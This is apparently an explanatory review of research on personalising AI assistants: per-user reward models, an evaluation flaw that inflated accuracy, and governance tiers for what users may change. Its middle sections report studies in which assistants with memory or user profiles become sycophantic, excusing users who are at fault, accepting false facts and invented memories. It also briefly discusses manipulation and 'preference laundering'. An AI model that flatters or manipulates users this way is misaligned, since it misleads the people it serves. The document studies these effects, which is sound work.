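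The code that prepared the data stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answers appeared inside brackets and quotation marks in the reward model's input. A model could find the preferred answer by looking for the one without brackets, and this worked equally well on the test data, which had the same flaw. Eldagla and colleagues found that correcting the formatting lowered test accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model before any fitting.

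The uncorrected 98% is far above the published 71.0%, so the published runs must have differed from this one. Even so, the 71.0% is no longer usable as evidence. Bose and colleagues also reported a gain on summaries of Reddit posts, from 63.7% for a pooled model to 66.5%. That result needs rechecking too, because the footnote refers to LoRe's reported accuracies in general.

### Separating shared tastes from personal ones

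Eldagla and colleagues wanted to know how much of a personalised model's accuracy comes from its personal part. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, splits each user's weights in two:

*w*ᵤ = *w̄* + δᵤ

The population term *w̄* is the same for everyone, and the per-user term δᵤ is how far one user departs from it. In the loan example, *w̄* is (0.25, 0.25), and the per-user terms are (0.75, −0.75) for user 1 and (−0.75, 0.75) for user 2. Training fits both parts together, with a separate penalty to keep each small. Setting every δᵤ to zero after training leaves a single model for everyone, and the resulting drop in accuracy measures how much the per-user terms contributed. In the example, doing so would turn two confident predictions into 50/50 guesses.

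They applied the method to PRISM and to Community Alignment, the dataset from Zhang and colleagues' five-country project. They used data from 200 people in Community Alignment who had answered in English, with a median of 225 usable pairs each, and from 1,029 people in PRISM, with roughly a tenth as much data per person. They computed all the embeddings with one open reward model, Skywork, which they left unchanged.

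On Community Alignment, the new method predicted 67% of the choices held back for testing, compared with 64% for Skywork alone. LoRe, run on the corrected data, predicted only 61%, despite reaching 99.5% on its training choices, so it had largely memorised them.

The entire three-point gain came from the population term. Removing the per-user terms changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019 (the spread between runs), or about six choices in a test of about 9,000 pairs. Eldagla and colleagues checked whether their penalty had suppressed the per-user terms, but removing it made no difference. Restricting the analysis to the 37 people with at least 250 pairs each made no difference either.

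In a different check, they predicted each person's choices in PRISM and Community Alignment with the weights fitted to that person, and then with the weights fitted to someone else chosen at random. The two sets of weights were equally accurate on each dataset. If the per-user terms had captured anything about individuals, swapping them should have lowered accuracy.

New users are the case for which these methods were designed. Eldagla and colleagues learned the features from 140 people, froze them, and fitted personal weights to the other 60 from varying numbers of choices:

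| Choices from each new user | Population term only | With a per-user term | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Fitting from five choices made predictions worse on average, though by no more than the variation between the three runs. The per-user term did not help at any of the four sizes, so a developer would have predicted these people's choices at least as well by treating them all alike. But a developer who compared the full personalised model only with Skywork would have seen a gain of about two percentage points and could easily have credited it to personalisation. PReF's human test does not rule out the same mistake.

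The population term favoured answers that were confident, fluent, helpful and well formatted. Choosing by length alone did no better than guessing. These labels are rough, because the researchers defined each concept with examples written by a language model. When a second model wrote the examples for "repetition", the resulting direction had little in common with the first and leaned slightly the other way. The population term also didn't carry over well between datasets. When fitted to PRISM, it predicted 60% of Community Alignment choices, fewer than Skywork did without any fitting.

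### Could the method have missed real differences?

A null result like this could mean that the data contain no personal preferences, or that the method can't find them. Eldagla and colleagues therefore tested the method on preferences they had planted.

One test used 60 simulated users, each of whom liked some qualities of an answer and disliked others. They all judged pairs of answers from the same pool, and at least two users disagreed on 37% of the pairs. A single direction shared by all users predicted 52% of the test choices, barely better than chance, while directions fitted to each user predicted 91%. The test also confirmed the limit on LoRe's weights. With one feature, LoRe scored 51% and the new method scored 89%. LoRe needed a second feature to match the new method.

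In another test, the researchers altered PRISM's embeddings to create two groups of users with opposite tastes. With 15 pairs per user, about as many as PRISM supplies, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Small samples are therefore enough to detect a strong, simple preference.

The planted preferences were easier to find than real ones are likely to be. The researchers discarded pairs on which a simulated user was nearly indifferent, and the simulated users never chose carelessly. The researchers also calculated the users' tastes from the same embedding that the method later used to recover them, so the test couldn't show whether the embedding omits something real people care about. Even so, the method matched only about half the simulated users to their own direction rather than someone else's. Eldagla and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to what their method can recover from these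 data, and don't claim that individual preferences are absent.

### Four possible explanations

The simplest explanation is a shortage of data per person. This is plausible for PRISM, where each person made so few choices that a weak preference could easily be missed. It fits Community Alignment less well, because even people with 250 pairs gained nothing, and PReF and reward features are supposed to work with a few dozen. Barreto and colleagues' bound suggests that there may also have been too few people. The features came from only 200, or 140 in the test on new users, which may not be enough to find the dimensions on which people differ.

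Noise in the choices may matter more. People choose quickly, change their minds and often face two answers they like about equally. If someone's personal taste shifts the gap in reward by 0.2, the chance that they choose one of two evenly matched answers rises from 50% to 55%. Detecting such a shift takes hundreds of choices, and even perfect knowledge of it would raise accuracy on those pairs by only five points. Eldagla and colleagues don't estimate how often their raters would have repeated their own choices, so it is unclear how much the 67% could be improved.

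The frozen embedding is the third possible cause. Skywork learned from pooled preferences, and Barreto and colleagues' comparison showed that features learned from pooled choices can lose what distinguishes users. Retraining more of the model for each person might recover those differences. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing the reward model's own parameters with two LoRA matrices, one shared by all users and one specific to each user. On Reddit summaries, the method predicted 74.65% of choices with Llama 3 8B, versus 73.25% for the best earlier method. The gain is small, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the personal matrix from that of the shared one, so it is only weak evidence that the frozen embedding is the cause.

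The last possibility is that people do agree about most of these answers. When Eldagla and colleagues allowed only one feature, the user's fitted taste was the reverse of the population's in 13 of 1,000 fits (200 users in each of five runs). But Zhang and colleagues found that people's values vary widely in the same five-country project, so agreement can't extend to every subject. It may be common on the pairs raters usually see, because two competent answers to the same question often differ mainly in quality, and people with very different values can agree on which is clearer.

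A fixed set of weights may also describe a person poorly. A user may want short answers about software and long ones about her mother's illness. If the features don't reflect that difference, her weights for length will average out near zero, and she will seem to have no preference. Value profiles partly fix this, because the system first rates how relevant each value is to the question.

### What the human test and the benchmark add

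PReF's volunteers did prefer the revised answers, and the way those answers were chosen may explain why the results look better than those from PRISM and Community Alignment. Shenfeld and colleagues generated a large pool of answers with deliberately varied attributes and picked the one that best matched each volunteer's weights. The answers in such a pool differ far more in style than two ordinary outputs do, so a small difference in taste could have a visible effect even if it has almost none on the pairs in a typical dataset. But the test didn't include a comparison with answers chosen for the average volunteer, so the preference could instead reflect a general improvement on GPT-4o.

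*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test in which the user's personal needs are supposed to determine which answer in each pair is better. It contains 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user, with a list of points that the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered those points and another that avoided them. Annotators rated how well the answers met the user's needs on a scale from 1 to 5, giving about 4.9 to answers that covered the points and about 1.5 to those that avoided them.

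The best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer 75.94% of the time in the lifestyle category without any information about the user. It did so by judging which answer was better in general. Ma and colleagues present the score as evidence that reward models struggle with personalisation, and they explain that many of the users' personal requirements overlap with what most people want. In some cases, the right answer may also have been easier to pick because it was better overall, since annotators rated the rejected answers 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness. Both facts are consistent with the idea that much of what looks like personal preference is shared taste.

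The benchmark also shows that explicit information about a person can be very useful. When given each user's list of points, another language model, Qwen2.5 32B, agreed with the annotators on which answer was better in 97.5% of pairs. Reward models scored lower when given the user's past questions in raw form. Converting those questions into a list of likely requirements first made up for the loss and often produced a small gain. Inferring what someone wants from indirect evidence seems to be the difficult part. The same problem recurs with digital twins, where personal data also bring only a weak gain.

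Personalized RewardBench can't show how much individuals differ in practice. Its answers were designed to satisfy or violate the list of points, but in ordinary use both answers might cover most of them. The annotators also weren't the people who asked the questions. Predicting preferences is only a step towards writing better answers. When Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models by their benchmark scores and by the quality of the answers the models helped select, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.26.

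### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would need the same people to judge the same answers more than once. Researchers could recruit several hundred participants and ask them all to judge the same 300 or so pairs of answers. Half the pairs would be ordinary outputs from current assistants, and half would be made to differ in style or values. A few weeks later, each participant would judge 50 of the pairs again.

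The repeated choices would set a ceiling on accuracy. If people repeated only 60% of their choices, no model could predict more than about 72% of them, and there would be little left for personal weights to explain beyond the 67% that a shared model already achieves. The researchers would then fit per-user terms from 5, 15, 50 and 200 choices, once with a frozen embedding and once with an embedding retrained on data that identify the rater. Each explanation predicts a different result:

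| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| People often reverse their own earlier choices | Noisy choices |
| People repeat their choices, but agree with others almost as often as with themselves | Real agreement |
| Per-user terms help only when there are many choices per person | Too little data |
| Per-user terms help only with the retrained embedding | The frozen embedding |

More than one could turn out to be true, and the answer could differ between the ordinary pairs and the deliberately varied ones.

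The second half of the experiment would fix a problem with PReF's human test. For each new prompt, the researchers would generate one pool of answers and select one with each of three sets of weights: the participant's own, the average of all participants', and those of another participant chosen at random. The participant would compare these answers with each other and with the assistant's default answer, without knowing which was which. If participants prefer the answers chosen with their own weights to those chosen with the average weights, the system has learned something about them as individuals. If they like both equally, and more than the default, the assistant has become better for everyone and the personal data were unnecessary.

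Such a test would need many more people than PReF's, which had 28 volunteers and a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. If people varied as much as those volunteers did, reducing the margin to 2.5 points would take around 400 participants. That is a small number for a company with hundreds of millions of users. The fitting is also cheap, since Eldagla and colleagues spent less than $15 on graphics processors for their whole project.

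## When an assistant that knows its user agrees too much

Commercial assistants mostly personalise by keeping notes about the user and adding the relevant ones to the prompt, which is simpler than using value profiles or personal reward models. In several studies, these notes made models more likely to agree with users who were wrong.

### What assistants remember

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's written instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Some saved memories are details the user asked it to keep, and it picks out others itself.

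A background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" combines information from many chats and keeps revising the result. ChatGPT looks for relevant details in it when they are likely to help, rather than searching all of it for every answer. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary leaves some things out. The list of sources that may appear under an answer can also be incomplete.

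Claude saves separate topics during a conversation, such as the user's job, the people in her life and how she likes to communicate, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. An older version, which a few organisations still use, updates a single summary every 24 hours and adds it to every new chat outside a project. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics. Google lets Gemini users choose which Google apps to connect and how the assistant uses their past chats.

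OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory by whether it carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays up to date. A system could do well on all of these and still agree with its user too much.

### One question answered three ways

Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong or has left out something important. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, and doesn't penalize a model for confirming a correct claim or respecting a genuine preference.

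Suppose the woman from the earlier examples did lend her brother the $2,000. She now asks, "My brother missed another repayment, so I cut off his phone without telling him. He's on my plan. Was I wrong?" The assistant remembers that she likes short answers, that her rent is due on the first, that her brother gets delivery jobs through his phone, and that she feels people take advantage of her.

| Type of answer | What the assistant might write | What it takes from memory |
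|---|---|---|
| Not personalised | "It's fair to want your money back, but you should have warned him first. Consider restoring his phone and agreeing on a repayment plan." | Nothing |
| Adapted | "Yes, you should have warned him. He also needs the phone for work, so he can't earn what he owes you. Turn it back on and ask for a payment before the first." | Her preferred length, his job and her rent date |
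| Sycophantic | "No. People have taken advantage of you for years, and you were right to stand up for yourself." | How she sees herself |

The adapted answer gives the same verdict as the first answer, because nothing in the assistant's memory excuses cutting him off without warning. The sycophantic answer treats her feelings about other people as evidence about what she did.

Memory can also change the assistant's verdict for good reasons. If she had mentioned last week that she'd warned her brother she would cut off his phone after one more missed payment, the assistant might be right to tell her she did nothing wrong. A remembered fact should affect the verdict only if it would also sway someone with no wish to please her.

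### Two weeks of real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the histories of real users. For two weeks, 38 US college students used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini for any text questions they would normally ask an AI model. They sent an average of 90 messages each, and the average conversation reached about 34,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

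The study distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery that protects the user's good opinion of herself. Perspective sycophancy is excessive mirroring of her viewpoint. An assistant can do this without telling her she is right, for example by explaining a news story in the terms her political side would use.

To measure agreement sycophancy, the researchers took ten disputes from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. ChatGPT rewrote the disputes as situations any student might face, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" Another model, GPT-4o, labelled an answer sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. In a sample of 300 answers, its labels matched the majority view of three human annotators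 81.5% of the time.

Five models answered these questions under three conditions: with no context, with a student's whole conversation, and with a memory profile. A model made the profile by extracting details about the student from the conversation, 5,000 tokens at a time. The researchers then gave the profile to the model being tested and asked for a personalised answer.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the whole conversation | Change with a memory profile |
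|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The disputes involved strangers on Reddit, so the students' histories contained no evidence about who was at fault. The increases are therefore hard to defend as useful adaptation.

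A profile contains less information than the conversation it came from, yet it had a much larger effect on the first three models. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise may matter more than the personal information. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the profile always came with the instruction. But they also asked students how accurately Claude and GPT-4.1 Mini had described their personalities, and the models did not agree significantly more with students who rated the descriptions as more accurate.

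Some of the effect of whole conversations has nothing to do with the user. When the researchers used unrelated AI-written conversations of the same length instead, sycophantic answers still rose by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Llama also produced nonsense for 38% of the students' conversations, which the researchers excluded. Its 25-point rise may therefore reflect trouble with long prompts as much as personalisation.

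GPT-5.1 was the only model that did not get significantly worse with either kind of personal context. But without any context, it excused the user more often than Gemini or Claude did.

The test of perspective sycophancy covered only Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini. Each model explained a policy that the US government could adopt on topics such as abortion, immigration and taxes, once with the student's conversation and once without. The students rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation matched their political views. On average, the conversation made no significant difference to the ratings. But explanations scored a quarter to half a point higher when the model had a very accurate idea of the student's politics than when it had none. Claude's guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 45% of students, and GPT-4.1 Mini's for 71%.

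This second effect is less clearly a fault. A student who asks about taxes may be glad to hear about a policy that her own side could support. Jain and colleagues accept that calling such mirroring "excessive" is a value judgement, but they worry that an assistant that always mirrors its user will reinforce political polarisation.

### Personal details that made models more critical

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) found that personal details can also make a model challenge its user more. They tested nine models on five datasets. They invented 500 user profiles with randomly chosen traits, such as age, education level and personality, and added one to each question without telling the model how to use it. GPT-4o-mini then compared the personalised answer with a generic one. If the details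 made no difference, each kind of answer would win half of the comparisons.

On 250 requests for personal advice, the personalised answer was more emotionally validating in 66% of comparisons and more hedged in 70%, but more accepting of the user's description of the problem in only 27%. The personalised answers were warmer, but also more likely to challenge the user's understanding of the problem.

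The result was the opposite in debates, where the model first argued for a position and the user then disagreed. The reply that took account of her personal details was more open to her view in 73% of comparisons. Adding neutral text unrelated to the user had no effect on the one model tested this way, so the extra length wasn't the cause.

Kelley and Riedl also ran ten-round arguments in which one copy of a Qwen model defended a position against a second copy. Telling the defender about its opponent did not significantly change how often it gave up its position. It gave up significantly more often when the opponent based its arguments on invented personal experience, and also when the opponent pressed for something it wanted immediately at the expense of its own long-term goal, as when someone who wants to avoid injury insists on extreme workouts.

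Their explanation is that the conversation gives the model a role, such as adviser or peer, and personal details strengthen the behaviour that goes with that role. Advisers use what they know about people to diagnose their problems. Peers in an argument look for common ground, and knowing more about the other person makes disagreeing feel harder. Models trained on human writing may reproduce both patterns.

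Roles alone can't explain why these findings differ from the results for the 38 students, who were also asking for advice. The closest comparison is Kelley and Riedl's own set of 250 Reddit disputes in which the user was at fault, where personal details made the answers more validating and more hedged but left the amount of blame unchanged. The most likely reason for the difference is the instruction to personalise. Jain and colleagues saw their largest increases when they gave that instruction. When they supplied only the conversation, Claude and GPT-4.1 Mini changed by just 2 and 4 points. The two studies also had no models in common.

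The added independence in personal advice may be less valuable than it sounds, because the judge recorded whether an answer challenged the user's view of her problem but not whether the challenge was justified. The models had received only the question, without its backstory, and a randomly chosen personality. An answer that reinterprets someone's problem based on a random trait is independent of her view but could easily be wrong.

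### What sets off the agreement

Memory can make a model more likely to accept plain falsehoods. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) includes 400 questions that invite sycophancy, based on long conversation records. Some contain a factual error connected with the user's interests. Others refer to an event the user never mentioned, or ask the model to take the user's side in a moral or social dispute. The table shows how well two models resisted, where 100 means complete resistance. The ranges cover four memory systems.

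| What the model should resist | GPT-4o-mini, no memory | GPT-4o-mini, with memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | 81 | 38–44 | 89 | 56–62 |
| Invented memories | 68 | 22–27 | 26 | 14–17 |
| Taking sides over values | 83 | 43–51 | 88 | 56–67 |

Giving models a record of past conversations made them more likely to go along with invented memories. This is the most surprising result, because a model with the record could check whether the event was in it. Gemini was poor at rejecting them even without the record.

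Across all the models and memory systems, overall scores on OP-Bench fell by 26.2% to 61.1%. Those figures also include irrelevant personal references and repetitive answers, which make up about three-quarters of the benchmark, so they don't measure sycophancy alone. Hu and colleagues found that memory systems retrieved notes even for unrelated questions. The models then gave the notes more than twice as much attention as the question, after allowing for length. (Attention is a measure of how heavily a model draws on each part of its prompt.)

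*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* used a test called PRISK to separate the effects of profiles and retrieved memories in 13 models. Profiles did more harm, lowering scores on a five-point scale of resistance to sycophancy by 2.08 points, compared with 0.56 for retrieved memories. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 76 to 10 out of 100 when given a profile, so GPT-5.1's steadiness in the student study doesn't extend to every later OpenAI model.

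They then took 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic answers and tested each with 20 profiles. For 57.8% of the questions, at least three-quarters of the profiles produced sycophancy. For only 5.5%, no more than a quarter did. In a separate test, however, reversing the preference stated in a profile reversed 94.8% of the answers. Sycophancy therefore occurs largely regardless of who the user is, but the answer the model gives depends on what she prefers.

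PRISK probably overstates the problem. Its judge scored how far a personalised answer had moved from a generic one towards the user's preferences, but some of that movement may be legitimate, such as suggesting a vegetarian restaurant to a vegetarian.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoided this difficulty by deciding in advance whether each claim deserved agreement. They tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to suit a particular invented user and labelled with the validity of its claim. Placing the matching user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. All 14 models got worse, by between 0.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini).

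This is much less alarming than the 45-point rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the student study. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also among these 14 models, so its rise here was at most 21.4 points. The size of the effect evidently depends on the questions and on how the prompt presents the profile.

Giving a model somebody else's profile made little difference in this test, which seems to conflict with PRISK's finding that most profiles have the same effect. The results probably differ because the messages in this test contained the claims. A stranger's profile gives the model no reason to accept a claim written for someone else, whereas PRISK's profiles included a preference that the answer could follow.

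The profile also had less effect when it was further from the message in the prompt. With 32,000 tokens of unrelated maths, science and coding questions between the two, the profile raised inappropriate agreement by only 3.87 points. Without a profile, conversations that revealed personal details still raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, even when they came from a different person.

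### How training contributes

A common explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer agreeable answers, and models learn this from their choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked three datasets of human preferences. In each, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one. The gap, as a share of all comparisons, was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable.

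The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right, so raters had a good reason for it. There were exceptions, such as when users made invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers from competing models. The difference for such claims was 23.4 points there, but −2.3 in Community Alignment, from Zhang and colleagues' five-country project. How developers collect preferences therefore seems to matter a great deal.

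AI judges can add to the problem. When the researchers asked Claude to write marking criteria for "supportiveness", the criteria rewarded answers that validated the user's views. The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model on criteria for 20 values like this one, and other copies on criteria for the opposite values. The copies trained on the original values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The researchers had picked values that were likely to show an effect, and 20 values picked at random gave mixed results. The experiment therefore shows how training could go wrong, but doesn't estimate how often it does.

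### What reduces it, and at what cost

Hu and colleagues tested five ways of processing memories between retrieval and the model's answer. Three prompt the model to consider whether the memories are relevant, and the other two condense them. The most effective methods improved OP-Bench scores by up to 20.0%, but lowered scores by up to 8.5% on a separate test of how well the assistant remembers and uses information about the user. Gentler methods preserved this ability but improved OP-Bench scores by 6.7% at most. Even the best combination scored well below the same model with no memory.

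PRISK's researchers tried having the model first consider whether it needed the personal information at all. This worked well against irrelevant references, such as an explanation of GDP in which Claude Haiku 4.5 brought up the user's career as a police officer. It worked less well against sycophancy:

| Model | Avoiding irrelevant references, before and after | Resisting sycophancy, before and after | Resisting sycophancy with no personal information |
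|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 96.5 → 100.0 | 20.3 → 48.0 | 99.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.5 → 81.0 | 0.4 → 21.0 | 55.1 |

A model can easily leave a user's job out of an answer, but her preferences can influence an answer that never mentions them. This also limits ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option for things it remembers, which according to OpenAI reduces future references but leaves the original source in place.

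Users can remove the influence of memory more reliably by turning it off. ChatGPT offers temporary chats that use no personal information, and Anthropic lets users switch off Claude's memory for a single chat if they do so before the first message. Without memory, though, the assistant couldn't remind the woman asking about her brother's phone that he needs it for work. It might also still flatter her, since when users were at fault, the five models in the student study excused them 30% to 73% of the time even with no context.

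Some more selective ideas remain untested. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the profile, or summarising it differently, when a question calls for correction. Jain and colleagues suggest that a system could detect sycophancy by generating a second answer without any context and comparing the two. In the phone example, this check would flag the sycophantic answer, because the verdict changes from yes to no, and accept the adapted answer. But it would also flag the case where she really had warned her brother, so the system would still need to judge whether the remembered fact justified the change.

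## A proposal for limits on personalisation

Most remedies for sycophancy work one question at a time, by judging whether a remembered fact should affect the answer. A company can also decide in advance which parts of an assistant's behaviour a user may change. In 2023, when ChatGPT did not yet adapt to individuals, Kirk and colleagues proposed a way to divide that decision between lawmakers, companies and users.

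### Three tiers of rules

The framework distinguishes the model provider, which makes a language model available, from the application provider, which builds a product on it. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

| Tier | What it contains | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Restrictions that nobody can lift | National or international law; the model provider must apply it | No terrorist content or threats of violence |
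| Two | Restrictions and requirements that a company chooses | The model provider or application provider | Present several viewpoints on contested topics |
| Three | Personal preferences | The user | Answer sarcastically |

A rule in a higher tier always overrides one in a lower tier. A user can't get bomb-making advice that Tier One forbids, or a sarcastic tutor from a company that requires politeness. Kirk and colleagues expect the assistant to refuse most requests that break a Tier One rule. If a request breaks a Tier Two rule, they suggest that the assistant could respond with a warning, an explanation or an offer of support.

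The model provider has the most power, because its limits carry over to every product that uses its model. Without any limits, application providers could offer models with sharply opposed politics, but too many limits would prevent them from adapting the model to their own customers.

Kirk and colleagues mostly leave open what belongs in each tier. They put illegal content in Tier One but give no principle for deciding which legal answers a company should forbid. For example, they suggest that models might express different political views within the limits of liberal democratic values, which would exclude fascism. Many countries allow people to express fascist opinions, so companies there would have to choose this limit themselves, and they could choose differently from one another.

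### How the risks would come about

Kirk and colleagues list benefits as well as risks, and the same mechanism often produces both. A personalised assistant should need fewer prompts, give more useful answers, and offer its user more control and a sense of companionship. It could also help society by serving people whose dialects or disabilities current models handle badly, representing a wider range of values, and making workers more productive.

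That usefulness can lead to dependence. A user has more reason to return to an assistant that suits her, and a company that earns money from her attention has an incentive to tune the assistant for engagement, as social media companies do with their feeds. She may also become attached to an assistant that seems to understand her. Kirk and colleagues cite reports of people falling in love with chatbots on the companion apps Replika and Character.AI.

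A filter bubble, in which someone mostly sees information that confirms what she already thinks, would come from a feedback loop. The user can only rate answers she has seen. The assistant learns from those ratings and gives her more of the same, so it gets no ratings that would show whether she would have liked something else. If it also uses similar users' preferences, it may make her more like them. Across a society, groups that hear less from each other may trust their own side's claims too readily, including false ones.

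Personalisation reduces privacy because it needs users' data, and a friendly assistant encourages them to reveal more. Hackers could steal this information, and it is unclear how a user could make a company remove what a trained model has learned about her. Gârbacea adds that even if a user never discloses her health, politics or sexual orientation, a system can infer them from preferences that seem harmless.

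An assistant is most likely to profile new users, because it knows little about them. It may make assumptions based on their age or country, or read too much into a remark. Kirk and colleagues criticise an earlier system that took "I miss my mum" as evidence that the speaker valued benevolence. Demographic guesses may not even be useful, since they barely improved the fit of advice in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiment.

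Some other risks concern who benefits. People who can't afford a good assistant may miss out, or wealthier people may keep their human doctors and lawyers while everyone else has to rely on a chatbot. Users also do unpaid work for the company whenever they give feedback. And someone could personalise a model for malicious purposes, such as producing misogynistic comments in bulk.

In 2023 the suggested risks of personalisation were mostly extrapolations from research on search engines, social media and recommender systems. Studies of sycophancy have since supported one part of the filter-bubble argument, that models adapt their answers to what a user already believes. These studies were too small and short to test whether this polarises a society.

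### The case against the average user

Gârbacea argues that training a model on pooled preferences is itself a harmful choice. Her theoretical argument draws on an impossibility theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Suppose a group wants a rule that turns its members' rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. Arrow proved that no rule can always meet all of these conditions:

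- If the group ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how its members rank those two.
- No one person's preferences always decide the result.

Arrow's result concerns rankings, while RLHF fits numerical scores, so Gârbacea uses the theorem only as a "conceptual motivation". The connection is closer than that, because a pooled reward model can amount to a Borda count, which breaks the third condition. In the earlier example with five people and three colours, red beats blue under Borda, but blue would have won by three votes to two if green had not been an option. A pooled model's ranking of two answers can likewise depend on which other answers the developer included.

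Arrow's theorem doesn't show that the resulting harm is large, or that separate models would serve people better. Gârbacea's case for both claims relies on what happens to minorities. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, a pooled model learns to be direct. The problem grows with the number of preferences. If people split 60–40 on directness, formality and length, and these tastes are independent, only about 22% of people are in the majority on all three.

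She therefore calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that some users gain and none lose. As evidence, she cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language tasks. However, Eldagla and colleagues found no gain from per-user terms, which is a reason for caution.

Gârbacea answers six objections. She responds to the claim that current assistants are good enough by arguing that satisfied users have nothing to compare them with, and that overall satisfaction hides how badly some people fare. On cost, she points to S-LoRA, a system that can run thousands of small model add-ons on one graphics processor. She accepts that preferences change, but argues that some are fairly stable and that a good system should adapt to the others as circumstances change. She also sees no need to improve models' general abilities first, since an answer pitched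 at the wrong level doesn't help the reader, however capable the model is.

Her reply about manipulation is less convincing. Critics worry that a model with a detailed profile of someone could use the arguments and emotional appeals most likely to work on that person. Gârbacea responds that pooled models manipulate people too, by pushing everyone towards the same norms. She cites research in which prolonged use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. That effect is worrying, but it is different from exploiting one person's weaknesses. Gârbacea herself warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually changes what a user wants to suit its own objectives while appearing to serve the user, and a detailed profile would make this easier.

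### Do the bounds bring back the average?

The sixth objection is that if every user has a different model, society loses the shared standards it needs to audit models and hold companies accountable. Gârbacea's answer is "bounded personalization", which sorts behaviour largely by whom it affects:

| Treatment | Behaviour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Personalise freely | Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise | It mainly affects the user |
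| Personalise with safeguards | Value-laden and sensitive topics, vulnerable users | It could reinforce harmful patterns |
| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms others | It affects other people |

The safeguards include showing users what the system has inferred about them and letting them correct or delete it. Gârbacea also wants personalised systems to expose people to diverse viewpoints and sometimes challenge their beliefs.

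Somebody has to decide what counts as harm or misinformation and how much exposure to other views is enough, and people disagree about all of this. Gârbacea proposes settling the bounds through open deliberation and procedures for contesting the outcome, much as legal systems make rules for people with different values. But this process also combines many people's preferences into one rule, so by her own argument the result can't be neutral.

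This proposal still aggregates people's preferences, but over a smaller range of behaviour. Averaging their tastes in things like the length of an explanation hurts minorities for little benefit, because people don't need to agree on them. Rules against helping users harm others need to be shared, because a rule that users could switch off wouldn't protect the people they might harm. The case for accuracy doesn't depend on how many people want it. Written rules are also easier to challenge than an average hidden inside a reward model.

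The bounds are least clear for politics, because whether the effect falls on the user or on other people depends on whether one considers a single conversation or the whole service. An answer that flatters one user's political views mainly affects her, but flattering millions of users in the same way could cause the polarisation that Kirk and colleagues fear.

Guan and colleagues proposed a similar hierarchy in 2025, in which the system satisfies personal preferences within limits set by helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In one of their examples, two users ask what happens after death. One gets a biological account of how brain activity and organ functions stop, while the other gets assurances from the Bible. Guan and colleagues treat both answers as compatible with honesty. Others might think an honest assistant should also make clear that the second answer is a matter of faith, and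 calling honesty a universal value doesn't settle that disagreement.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic let users change

Developers have since written detailed rules of their own. OpenAI first published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in May 2024. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gives every rule one of five levels of authority:

| Level | Who can change the rule | Example |
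|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, within a conversation | No help with building weapons of mass destruction |
| System | OpenAI | Rules that vary with the user's age |
| Developer | The company building a product on the model | Defaults for that company's product |
| User | The user or developer, by explicit instruction | Honesty and an objective point of view |
| Guideline | The user or developer, explicitly or by implication | Avoiding swearing |

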